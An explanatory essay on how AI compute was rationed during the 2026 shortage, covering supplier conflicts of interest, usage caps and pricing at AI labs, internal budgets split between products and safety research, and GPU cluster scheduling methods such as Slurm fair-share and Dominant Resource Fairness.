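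Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has been moving work to Muse Spark, its own newer model. Meta also asked staff to use AI sparingly, although *Google caps Meta's use of Gemini AI models* (The Indian Express) reports that it had earlier said it would judge employees' performance by their use of AI tools.

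A supplier in Google's position has a conflict of interest. If it refuses a competitor, it keeps the chips and may also slow the competitor down. It would normally lose the competitor's payments, but in a shortage another customer will take the same chips at about the same price, so the supplier loses almost no revenue. It can also cite the shortage as a respectable reason for refusing.

None of this shows that Google treated Meta unfairly, because Meta could lose the most capacity even under a rule that ignores who competes with Google. Suppose customers want 100 units of capacity and Google has 80. Meta wants 40 units, and 60 small customers want one each. If Google cuts everyone by 20 per cent, Meta loses eight units and each small customer loses a fifth of one. If Google instead limits every customer to 20 units, Meta loses 20 units and the small customers lose nothing.

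There is also good evidence that the shortage was real. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a lack of compute had held back cloud growth in the first quarter, and Google later agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. But even in a real shortage, Google can choose whose compute to cut. To detect favouritism, an investigator would need to compare Meta's cut with the cut to an equally large customer that doesn't compete with Google, and with any cut to Google's own products. Google and Meta declined to comment on the report.

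Suppliers can reply that their contracts oblige them to deliver, but this protects only capacity that customers have already reserved. Google reportedly refused to sell Meta some of the additional capacity it wanted. Suppliers also have a reputation to protect, since a cloud company that denies one customer capacity to help its own products will frighten the others. That is a good reason to trust a supplier when customers can easily leave, but a weaker one in a shortage, when other suppliers have no chips to offer either.

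The revenue a customer brings in protects its access to compute better when the supplier also shares in the customer's success. In April, Nadella said that Microsoft wanted to serve OpenAI well, even though ChatGPT competes with Copilot. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, receives a cut of its revenue, and can use its models in Copilot without paying royalties until 2032. A supplier with no such stake earns only the competitor's payments, which it can easily replace by selling to other customers when chips are scarce.

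### Outages at Anthropic

A lab that sells access to its models must make similar choices among many more customers. If it accepts more work than its chips can handle, the service slows down or fails. Anthropic's systems failed often from mid-February 2026 as its sales soared. In the 90 days to 8 April, its API was working 98.95 per cent of the time, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. Software companies typically promise 99.99 per cent.

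These percentages look close until one converts them into time. There are 2,160 hours in 90 days:

$$2{,}160 \times 1.05\% \approx 23\ \text{hours}$$

$$2{,}160 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.22\ \text{hours} = 13\ \text{minutes}$$

If all 23 hours of downtime had fallen during working hours, eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, a customer would have lost over 4 per cent of its working time. Failures from lack of capacity are most likely when demand is highest, so many businesses probably lost more than the headline 1 per cent. The uptime figure doesn't separate these failures from outages with other causes, such as faulty software.

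David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, thought Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the best model for businesses but moved his company's AI agent to OpenAI because of outages. Outages drive away the customers who can switch most easily, and these may not be the ones the lab would choose to lose.

OpenAI was also short of compute. Use of its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, and the company closed its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products.

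### How providers limit use

Providers would rather restrict some customers early than have the service fail for all of them. They can do this in several ways, and each affects different people.

A **rate limit** caps how much a customer can use per minute, usually with some room for short bursts. Suppose a customer's allowance refills at 100,000 tokens a minute and can build up to a reserve of 500,000. An agent that uses 300,000 tokens a minute drains the reserve by 200,000 a minute, so it can run at full speed for two and a half minutes:

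$$\frac{500{,}000}{300{,}000 - 100{,}000} = 2.5\ \text{minutes}$$

After that it slows to a third of its speed. If it stops completely, the reserve takes five minutes to refill. Someone typing questions into a chatbot would probably never notice this limit. Rate limits protect a service from sudden surges, but they can still allow a lot of use in total. At a constant 100,000 tokens a minute, a customer would use 4.3 billion in 30 days.

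**Session caps** limit total use over a longer period, such as five hours, a day or a week. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes several such changes in spring 2026. In March, Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas and sold extra use at API prices. GitHub announced new limits on Copilot on 10 April, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model. OpenAI changed its Plus plan for Codex, its coding agent, to favour many short sessions across the week over a few intensive ones. These caps are hardest on people who work in bursts, because a programmer who saves a project for Saturday can use up a daily quota by lunchtime, even after using nothing since Monday.

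**Peak rules** tighten usage limits at busy times. In late March, Anthropic reduced the number of tokens people could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. One user who hadn't reached a limit in weeks hit one in about 45 minutes. Anthropic also temporarily doubled allowances outside busy hours. If some people move to quieter hours, the provider can serve more users with the same chips. But the restricted hours ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. in Singapore, so people in Singapore, who paid the same subscription price, could avoid them much more easily.

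**Metering** means charging for each token. Under a flat fee, an extra request costs users nothing, so they have little reason to stop an agent that is doing something useless. In early April OpenAI moved its business customers from a flat charge per Codex message to a charge per token. The flat charge had become hard to sustain because one message can start an hour of agent work. GitHub Copilot began charging by use on 1 June. By the end of that month its revenue had, in Microsoft's words, "accelerated over 60%" from the previous quarter, and businesses were still adding subscriptions. Customers evidently accepted metered pricing, but higher revenue doesn't show that they wasted less compute.

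Metering shifts the cost to heavy users and makes their bills harder to predict. Large customers may respond by limiting their own use. Microsoft's Windows and Office division reportedly told its engineers to wind down their use of Anthropic's Claude Code by the end of June, partly to save money and partly to move them to Microsoft's own coding tool.

**Paid priority** lets customers pay for faster service or a larger allowance. OpenAI's $100 Pro plan, introduced in April for long coding sessions, offers a larger allowance. When every chip is busy, serving one customer faster delays another. Faster service is also worth less to each buyer as more people buy it.

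**Batch processing** is for work that can wait. A customer sends many requests together, accepts the results hours later and pays less for each token. The provider can run them at night on chips that would otherwise be idle. This is one of the few methods that can leave everyone better off. A company sorting a million old emails loses nothing by waiting until morning, but the discount doesn't help someone who needs an answer during a meeting.

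**Smaller default models** save compute without making anyone wait. Copilot has an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task, and by October 2026 it handled 90 per cent of queries. Microsoft says the aim is the best combination of quality, speed and cost, and a small model is often good enough for a simple question. But a provider short of chips has a reason to choose small models more often. Users may then get worse answers without knowing why, whereas they know when they have reached a usage cap.

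**Higher prices** are the traditional response to a shortage. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent in late 2025. Labs were more reluctant to raise theirs because they were competing fiercely for users, who might leave and not come back. A lab that keeps its prices low during a shortage gains users, but those users then face caps and outages. Anthropic's token prices fell in autumn 2026, despite the shortage it had described to investors.

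### Price, queue or quota

All these methods ration compute by price, queue, quota or some mixture of them. To see how the results differ, suppose a provider can run 100 jobs in the next hour. A bank wants to run 60 jobs and would pay up to $10 for each. A startup wants to run 60 and would pay up to $6 each, and a charity wants to run 30 and would pay up to $3 each.

| Method | Bank's jobs | Startup's jobs | Charity's jobs | Total value |
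|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $6 a job | 60 | 40 | 0 | $840 |
| Queue, if jobs arrive in random order | 40 | 40 | 20 | $700 |
| Equal quotas, with unused places shared out | 35 | 35 | 30 | $650 |

Pricing produces the most value because the jobs worth most to their owners run first. It also gives the provider $600 of the $840. But "value" here means what each customer would pay, which depends on how much money that customer has. Under pricing, none of the charity's jobs would run, even though they might help more people than the bank's.

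A queue favours customers who can tolerate delay, even though it treats everyone the same. A badly designed one also favours whoever tries most often, such as a program that resends a refused request every second all night, when a person would give up after a few attempts. Making customers wait is also more wasteful than charging them, because the provider receives the money they pay but nobody benefits from the time they lose.

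Quotas stop one large customer from crowding out everyone else, and they let people plan. But some low-value jobs run while more valuable ones wait. Customers may also open several accounts to get several quotas, so the provider has to check who they are.

Allowing customers to sell their quotas would recover the lost value. At $6 each, the charity could sell its 30 places for $180, twice what its own jobs are worth to it. The bank would buy 25 and the startup five. The same jobs would run as under pricing, but the charity would earn money. A provider might still object if a competitor could buy up places this way.

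Providers more often combine a quota with a price. Each subscriber gets a basic allowance, which protects light users, and pays for any use beyond it. Windsurf adopted this arrangement in March 2026, and Nadella described Microsoft's subscriptions in similar terms in April. By late 2026 Microsoft was extending the arrangement from programmers to office workers. It planned to turn on charges for extra use by default on 1 December for Copilot customers with up to 300 subscriptions. The default spending limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and customers can set it to zero.

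That limit protects customers from a surprising bill, but it does less to keep demand within Microsoft's capacity at busy times. A thousand users who are well within their monthly limits can all start an agent at 10 on Monday morning. Unless the price of a credit rises at that moment, Microsoft will need a queue or a rate limit to decide whose agent runs first.

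## Dividing compute among teams inside a lab

A lab's staff don't pay for the compute they use, so managers ration it by setting a budget. Within a quarter, a lab can change how it divides its compute much more than it can change the total, because it orders chips a year or more ahead. When it places those orders, it is still unsure how much compute it will need. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling this a "cone of uncertainty".

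OpenAI reassesses its regular compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune's sources knew the process through the Superalignment team, a safety group whose requests for compute OpenAI repeatedly refused. A quarterly budget lets researchers plan their experiments, but three months is too long to wait when a product suddenly becomes popular, so someone needs the power to change the budget mid-quarter.

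### How OpenAI splits its compute

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview reported by Business Insider that the company's top executives first divide compute between research and products. He said the heads of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips from day to day.

In August 2025 OpenAI's research heads were Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, according to *The power shift inside OpenAI*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, planned to stay directly involved in compute, and Fidji Simo was about to take charge of consumer products.

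The executives decide how much compute research gets in total before Chen and Pachocki compare individual research projects, so those projects can't compete directly with product features. If a researcher has an experiment that is worth more than the least useful product feature, she has to persuade the research heads, who then have to ask the executives to reconsider the total.

In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called discussions about compute allocation the "most intense internal conversations" at OpenAI. He said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have.

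Several of the people involved have since changed jobs. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, and Brockman took over the product organisation (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). Simo left in July but remains an adviser. Brockman told reporters in July that he had been very focused on compute and on building models in 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). He therefore knows how much compute each product takes from the researchers, but since April he has also had his own products to defend.

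In August 2025 the head of the safety team was due to report to Altman. By spring 2026 the team reported to Chen, while Altman concentrated on raising money and building data centres, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post relaying a report by The Information. If that is right, Chen oversees safety research and also helps to divide the compute it competes for. A safety team that he turns down can appeal only to someone above its own boss. In August 2026, Axios reported that the head of safety was leaving.

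### An image craze and the end of Sora

OpenAI's executives have overridden the research budget at short notice. In March 2025 the company released an image generator so popular that there wasn't enough compute to serve it. OpenAI moved "a bunch of compute" from research to the product, which Brockman described as "sacrificing the future for the present" in a company video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Brockman was arguing that OpenAI needed more compute, so he had a reason to emphasize the damage. Gizmodo read his account partly as an excuse for falling behind Google.

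A year later, OpenAI instead closed a product, its video app Sora, partly to free chips. Sora, which turned written descriptions into short videos, had launched only in September 2025. In March 2026, Simo told staff that the company would focus on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios.

Generating video takes a lot of compute. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 images, and each has to follow smoothly from the one before. OpenAI could have kept Sora and capped its use more tightly, but even a small product needs chips to keep a copy of its model running day and night, chips in reserve for busy hours, and chips for experiments on the next version. Closing the product frees all of these chips, but it is harder to undo than a tighter cap because the users will have gone elsewhere.

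OpenAI wanted to use Sora's chips for other products, so closing Sora isn't evidence that it had begun to put research ahead of customers. We also don't know how much compute the closure saved. OpenAI might have closed Sora even with chips to spare if it wanted fewer products.

### Google's formal process and its exceptions

Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for an October 2026 report that Hindustan Times republished. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he took a chairman role in August, had been frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

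The best-known dispute involves Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him and some of his researchers back from his startup, Character.AI, and made him a co-lead of Gemini. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to the Journal, which doesn't say how it learned of the note.

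Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. The timing suggests that the cut contributed to his decision, but he didn't say so publicly. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* quotes him praising his colleagues and Google thanking him for his work. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports Chen's announcement that Shazeer would lead OpenAI's research on model architecture. Chen helps divide OpenAI's research compute, so he was in a position to promise Shazeer some, but nobody has reported that he did.

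Former Google employees have also said that researchers there must deal with internal politics to get compute. These accounts agree, but they may all be biased in the same direction, because people whose projects lost chips have more reason than others to talk to reporters.

An override like Brin's could still be the right decision. A formal process tends to favour projects that are easy to justify on paper, while a founder can back a strange idea before it has results and react faster than a committee. But an override disrupts other teams' plans. A team that loses half its chips midway through a ten-week training run can save its progress and continue, but the remaining five weeks of work will take ten. Other teams may then ask for more chips than they need in case the same thing happens to them.

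### Anthropic's shared pool

Anthropic has disclosed more about how its compute is split than about how it makes that decision. In its October 2026 stock-market filing, it describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't explain how it chooses the split, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, has led some of the company's largest chip deals, but it isn't publicly known who divides the chips once they arrive.

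Anthropic's board could presumably overrule its executives. After the share sale, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, will have chosen a majority of the directors. A company controlled by the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board is unlikely to debate how chips are divided in a single quarter, but it could require a minimum amount of compute for a particular kind of work.

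To share compute freely among its teams, Anthropic must be able to run the same work on chips from different makers. Code tuned for a Google TPU doesn't run on an Nvidia GPU without changes. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has built its own software layer to spread work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Without such a layer, the company would have several smaller pools of compute, and one team could run short while another had chips to spare.

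The filing also gives a rare view of how a lab divides its compute spending. Anthropic provided the figures for total compute and for serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| Compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
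| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

Anthropic's spending rose by $6.62 billion. About a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers, and at least 70 per cent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. During this period, Anthropic's service kept failing and the company tightened customers' usage limits. It evidently didn't move every available chip to customers when capacity was short.

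These are shares of spending, and the shares of chip-hours may be different because older chips cost less per hour than new ones and compute rented at short notice costs more. A six-month total also doesn't show how compute was divided at any given time. The largest category presumably combines capability research, safety research and the coding agents that Anthropic's own staff use, so the figures don't show how much each received.

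Anthropic eased the shortage partly by buying more compute, but keeping both customers and researchers supplied was expensive. Its compute bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire first half, according to Sacra. Revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, a sum equal to about half the quarter's bill.

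### Comparing the value of the last chip

A general rule in economics for dividing scarce resources implies that a lab should move compute between uses until the last chip adds the same value in each. If the last chip adds more value in research than in products, moving a chip from products to research raises the total value.

Suppose a lab has ten blocks of chips. The table gives the weekly value of each extra block, in millions of dollars. Each extra block given to customers or research is worth less than the one before, because the lab handles the most valuable requests and runs the best experiments first.

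| Use | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Research | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The best split gives six blocks to customers and four to research, for a total value of $132 million. The last customer block is worth $10 million and the last research block is worth $9 million. Either would be worth only $8 million if moved to the other use.

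Customers get an average of $15 million from each of their blocks of compute, while research gets $10.5 million. A manager who compared only these averages might give customers every block. If each additional block for customers were still worth $2 million less than the one before, the total value would drop to $110 million.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. This is an average, so we can't use it to work out how much one more chip for customers would have earned. Some of the credit for the revenue also belongs to research, because customers were paying for models that earlier research had produced.

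In symbols, let $V_i(x_i)$ be the value that use $i$ gets from $x_i$ chips. When the lab can divide its chips finely, every use that receives any chips should have the same marginal value, $\lambda$:

$$V_1'(x_1) = V_2'(x_2) = \dots = \lambda$$

$\lambda$ is what one more chip would be worth to the lab, so it is also the most the lab should pay to rent one. If even the first chip in some use is worth less than $\lambda$, that use should get no chips. OpenAI may have come to see Sora as roughly such a use.

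The rule works less well when a project needs many chips at once. A training run that needs four blocks may produce nothing useful with three. A lab that moved one block at a time would stop early because each of the first three moves would be a loss, even if the completed run would be worth far more than what the four blocks produced elsewhere. Managers have to compare whole projects in such cases.

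### Why labs can't just apply the rule

No lab has a table like the one above. The customer row is hard to fill in, and the research row is mostly guesswork, because many experiments fail and a few change the whole field. In 2017, Google could hardly have put a dollar value on giving the transformer's inventors another week of chips. A lab can average over many experiments, but it still has to judge which kinds of research will prove valuable in three years, and its experts will disagree.

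Revenue, by contrast, appears almost immediately. When a product runs out of chips, the lab can count the refused requests and cancelled subscriptions within days, but a delayed experiment produces no such evidence. Executives under pressure to choose between research and a product will tend to favour the product, as OpenAI did in March 2025.

Financial targets can strengthen this tendency. According to UA.News, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it seeks to raise its revenue per dollar of compute. Moving a chip from research to paying customers raises that ratio right away. The damage from weaker models comes later and is hard to trace to any one decision.

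Managers also rely on teams to say how much compute they need, and teams have good reasons to exaggerate. Suppose two teams each need 50 units and the lab has 80, which it divides in proportion to requests. If both teams ask for 50, each gets 40. If one asks for 100 instead, it gets 53, more than it can use, and the other gets 27. By the next quarter, both will ask for 100, and the lab will know less about what either needs.

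One solution is to give every team an equal share, up to what it asks for. The exaggerating team then gets 40 whether it asks for 50 or 100. But this has the same weaknesses as equal quotas for customers, and a manager can get around it by splitting one team into two. Another solution is to reduce the budget of any team that leaves its chips idle, although a team that expects this may run pointless jobs to look busy. A better solution is to have someone who understands the research read the requests and remember which teams overstated their needs last time.

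A researcher's standing in the lab also affects how much compute their team gets. A famous researcher can get a meeting with the chief executive, and the lab has to consider what it would lose if that person left. Fortune (2026) suggested that compute may have been a significant factor when staff left Thinking Machines, a young lab without access to a vast cluster, for OpenAI. But a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the departures had more to do with money, so a lab may overestimate how many people it can keep by giving them compute.

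Giving extra compute to a researcher who might leave can be sensible. If Google valued Shazeer at anything like the $2.7 billion it had paid, a few thousand extra chips would have been cheap by comparison. But his colleagues would notice. If threatening to leave gets results, more people will do it, and junior researchers with good ideas will lose chips to people with better job offers.

### A budget when customer demand rises

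Labs can't calculate the best split every week, so it helps to decide in advance who will lose compute if customers suddenly need more. Suppose a lab gives 45 per cent of its compute to customers, 40 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. It keeps 5 per cent as a flexible pool for unplanned requests and 5 per cent spare in case machines fail.

Customer demand then rises by a fifth, to 54 per cent of the lab's compute, so the lab has to find nine percentage points elsewhere. The table compares three ways to do this.

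| Use | Before | Cut in proportion | Pool first, with a floor for safety | Pool and spare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 45 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Capability research | 40 | 32.8 | 36 | 40 |
| Safety research | 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Flexible pool | 5 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Under the first rule, capability research, safety research and the pool lose the same proportion of their compute. Together they have 50 points and must give up nine, so each loses 18 per cent. Safety research falls from 5 points to 4.1, a loss of 9,000 chips in a lab with a million.

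If a lab responds to rising customer demand by cutting every group's compute by the same percentage, it has decided that safety research should shrink whenever its products do well. The equal percentages make this look fair, but more customers may well mean more safety work, because more people are using the models and finding ways to misuse them.

Under the second rule, the lab empties the pool and keeps safety from falling below 5 points. It takes the remaining four points from capability research, which drops to 36. Capability research seems to do better under this rule than under the first, even though safety is protected, because the pool absorbs most of the cut. But if capability researchers normally use the whole pool, they have 36.9 points in total under the first rule and 36 under the second. In that case, the floor moves 0.9 points from capability research to safety.

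The result is different if safety researchers also rely on the pool. Suppose they normally use two of its five points, which gives them seven points of compute in total. Under the first rule they keep 4.1 points plus two-fifths of what is left in the pool, or about 5.7 in total. Under the second they have only 5, because the lab empties the pool first, so the floor that was supposed to protect them leaves them worse off. A safety team negotiating for a floor should therefore count all the compute it uses, including anything it borrows from the pool.

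The third rule cuts neither research budget, so it will probably be popular in the week of the surge. But it leaves only one percentage point of compute spare. If 3 per cent of the machines then fail, the lab has to take compute from somebody anyway, with no time to plan.

If demand rises by another fifth, customers need 10.8 more points and the rules diverge further. Under the first rule, safety falls to about 3 points. Under the second, the pool is already empty, so capability research takes the entire cut and drops from 36 points to 25.2, a loss of 30 per cent. Its managers would then have a strong incentive to argue that the floor was meant only for normal times. The lab should settle beforehand who may suspend the floor, and for how long.

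All three rules also assume that customers should get the whole nine points. A lab could instead give them five and use caps or higher prices to limit the remaining demand. Under the marginal-value rule, the lab would compare the value of the last of those nine points with the value of the research it displaces, but a lab that has written "customers first" into its budget doesn't have to make that comparison.

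A cut meant to last a few weeks can become permanent, even after demand falls again. If the lab bases the next quarter's budget on what each team used in the last one, safety starts from 4.1 points instead of 5 and stays there unless someone successfully argues for reversing the cut. The lab can prevent this by writing down the original shares and a date for restoring them.

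## Scheduling jobs on a shared cluster

A budget sets how much compute each team may use, but not which jobs run on which chips at a given time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters. Researchers submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger one. That is too many to place by hand, so labs use a scheduler, which follows rules that the cluster's managers choose.

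### From submission to a running job

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 64 GPUs for three days. She submits a job, a script that specifies the program to run, the number of GPUs it needs and usually a time limit.

When a researcher requests GPUs, the scheduler checks the request against her team's quota, the amount of compute the team may use under normal conditions. If the quota is 200 GPUs and her colleagues are using 150, a strict scheduler makes her wait if she requests more than 50. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes a more generous rule that Microsoft used in 2017. Microsoft's cluster manager, Philly, lent a group GPUs that other groups weren't using. Once 90 per cent of all GPUs were busy, Philly could stop jobs to restore each group's fair share.

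Her job then joins a queue, where the scheduler ranks it by priority. When it nears the front, the scheduler looks for 64 free GPUs that are close together. Philly spent two or three minutes collecting GPUs for a job. If it couldn't get them all, it released the ones it had and tried again two minutes later. After several failed attempts it accepted GPUs that were further apart.

A scheduler can preempt a running job, which means stopping it to give its chips to a job of higher priority. At Meta, a job had to run for two hours before the scheduler could preempt it, and no job could run for more than seven days.

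To limit the lost work, her program regularly saves a checkpoint, a file with everything it needs to continue later. If the scheduler stops the job 40 minutes after the last checkpoint, she loses 40 minutes of work on 64 GPUs, or about 43 GPU-hours. The job goes back into the queue and resumes from the checkpoint when GPUs are free. A program that saves no checkpoints has to start from the beginning.

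### Why large training jobs are hard to share

A job that divides every step of its calculation among 64 GPUs can't start with 60 and add the other four later. The scheduler has to assign all 64 at once, which engineers call gang scheduling. If it holds free GPUs until it has enough, they sit idle. If it gives them to smaller jobs, the 64-GPU job may never start.

Free GPUs also tend to be scattered across servers. If ten servers have two free GPUs each, 20 are free, but a job that needs eight in one server can't run. When two-thirds of Philly's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5 per cent of its servers were completely empty. Jeon and colleagues found that this fragmentation caused about 80 per cent of the time that multi-GPU jobs spent waiting. The rest occurred because groups had used up their quotas, so raising quotas would have addressed only the smaller cause of delay.

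Philly could start a job sooner by spreading it over more servers, but the job then ran less efficiently. Jobs with 16 GPUs kept the GPUs busy 44 per cent of the time on two servers and 29 per cent on eight. On eight servers, the jobs had to exchange more data over the network and compete with other jobs.

Placement matters at a much larger scale too. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Arnold, a scheduler tested at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Arnold assigns the parts of a job that exchange the most data to GPUs near each other in the network. It sped up a training job on more than 9,600 GPUs by 10.6 per cent compared with ByteDance's earlier system. At that rate, a run that takes 30 days with Arnold would have taken about 33 days with the earlier system and used over 700,000 more GPU-hours.

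To get such a placement, Arnold reserves a zone of the cluster before the large job is due to start. Other jobs can use the zone only if Arnold predicts that they will finish in time. Some GPUs will be idle as the start date approaches, but even if half of the 9,600 GPUs were idle for 12 hours, the lab would lose 57,600 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the better placement saves.

### When one machine fails

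A large job is also more likely to break down, because one faulty machine can stop all the others. If a job uses $N$ servers and each fails at a rate of $r$ a day, the average time between failures is:

$$\text{time between failures} = \frac{1}{N \times r}$$

Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on the larger Meta cluster, where each server had eight GPUs. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in each failure but takes time itself. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

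$$\text{best interval} \approx \sqrt{2 \times \text{time to save} \times \text{time between failures}}$$

Each failure wastes the restart time plus, on average, half a checkpoint interval of work. The table applies these formulas to Meta's failure rate, assuming that saving a checkpoint and restarting each take five minutes. It excludes queueing time.

| GPUs in the job | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time spent on useful work |
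|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 2.2 hours | 92% |
| 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 66 minutes | 85% |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 33 minutes | 70% |

A lab that moves from 1,024 GPUs to 16,384 therefore gets about 12 times as much useful work from 16 times as many chips, even if the network causes no other delay. Faster checkpoints help a lot. If saving a checkpoint took one minute instead of five, the largest job would spend 83 per cent of its time on useful work.

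These figures are approximate. Kokolis and colleagues also reported that jobs with 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours, far more often than the formula predicts. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that jobs with about 4,000 GPUs lasted around ten hours. The failure rate varied sevenfold during the study, as engineers fixed some faults and discovered others.

The network was among the most common causes of failure at Meta, along with file storage and GPUs. At OpenAI, a whole training job failed if the link between a GPU's network interface and the nearest switch failed, according to *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and partners including Nvidia and Microsoft developed a protocol that splits each transfer across hundreds of paths and stops using a faulty path within microseconds. During training, several links a minute went down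 briefly without measurably slowing the job. This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figure for the GPU-hours saved, but it suggests that a failure rate measured on Meta's older network may be too high for newer ones.

### Fair-share priority

Meta's clusters and many university clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD. Slurm gives each waiting job a score. SchedMD's *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019) sets out the formula, which in simplified form is:

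$$\text{priority} = w_1 \times \text{age} + w_2 \times \text{fair share} + w_3 \times \text{size} + w_4 \times \text{service class}$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the managers choose the weights. Age is how long the job has waited. A service class is a label such as "urgent" or "low priority".

The fair-share factor compares what a team has used with the share of the cluster that managers have assigned to it. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* defines it as:

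$$F = 2^{-\text{usage}/\text{share}}$$

A team that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. One with a 20 per cent share that has used 40 per cent of the compute gets $2^{-2}$, or 0.25. One with a 5 per cent share that has used 2.5 per cent gets $2^{-0.5}$, or 0.71, so its next job scores higher, other things being equal. The rule changes only the order of the queue. It doesn't reserve 5 per cent of the chips for the small team, which may still wait a long time if no running jobs finish.

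Recent use counts more than old use. With a half-life of one week, an hour used four weeks ago counts one-sixteenth as much as an hour used today. With a short half-life, a team can take over the cluster for a few days and soon recover its priority, while a long one can leave a team at the back of the queue for months after a single big project.

The weights can matter more than the factors. Suppose fair share has a weight of 1,000 and age a weight of 500, with the age factor reaching 1 after a week. A job that the heavy user submitted a week ago scores 250 + 500 = 750, while a new job from the small team scores about 707, so the heavy user's job goes first. Managers may want this, since the heavy user's jobs could otherwise wait forever, but they should work through such cases before choosing the weights. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* warns of a simpler mistake, which is setting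 a weight too low. If the fair-share weight is only 10, jobs with factors of 0.595 and 0.500 get the same fair-share score.

In the classic version, a researcher who has run nothing can also start near the back because of a colleague's use. In SchedMD's example, two people share an account. One has used far more than the account's allocation, and the other, who has used nothing, gets a factor of only 0.125. Slurm has used a different method, Fair Tree, by default since 2019. It ranks accounts before it ranks the people in them, so colleagues' use still affects a researcher's place.

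### Sharing more than one resource

Jobs need CPUs and memory as well as GPUs, in proportions that vary from job to job. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a way to divide several resources at once. A user's dominant resource is the one they need the largest fraction of, relative to the cluster's total. The rule gives each user the same fraction of the cluster's total supply of their dominant resource.

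Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. One of Ann's tasks takes a ninth of the processors and two-ninths of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. One of Ben's takes a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so his dominant resource is processors.

If Ann runs $y$ tasks and Ben runs $z$, equal dominant shares require:

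$$\frac{4y}{18} = \frac{3z}{9}$$

The largest solution that fits is three tasks for Ann and two for Ben. Ann gets 12 of the 18 GB of memory and Ben gets six of the nine processors, so each gets two-thirds of the cluster's supply of the resource they need most. All nine processors are in use, and 4 GB of memory are left over.

Neither Ann nor Ben would want to swap allocations, because Ann could run only half a task with Ben's 2 GB, and Ben could run only one with Ann's three processors. Ben can't gain by lying either. If he claims that each task needs 6 GB, the rule gives him 4.5 processors instead of six, enough for one and a half tasks. Each can also run at least as many tasks as with half of every resource, which gives them a reason to share a cluster.

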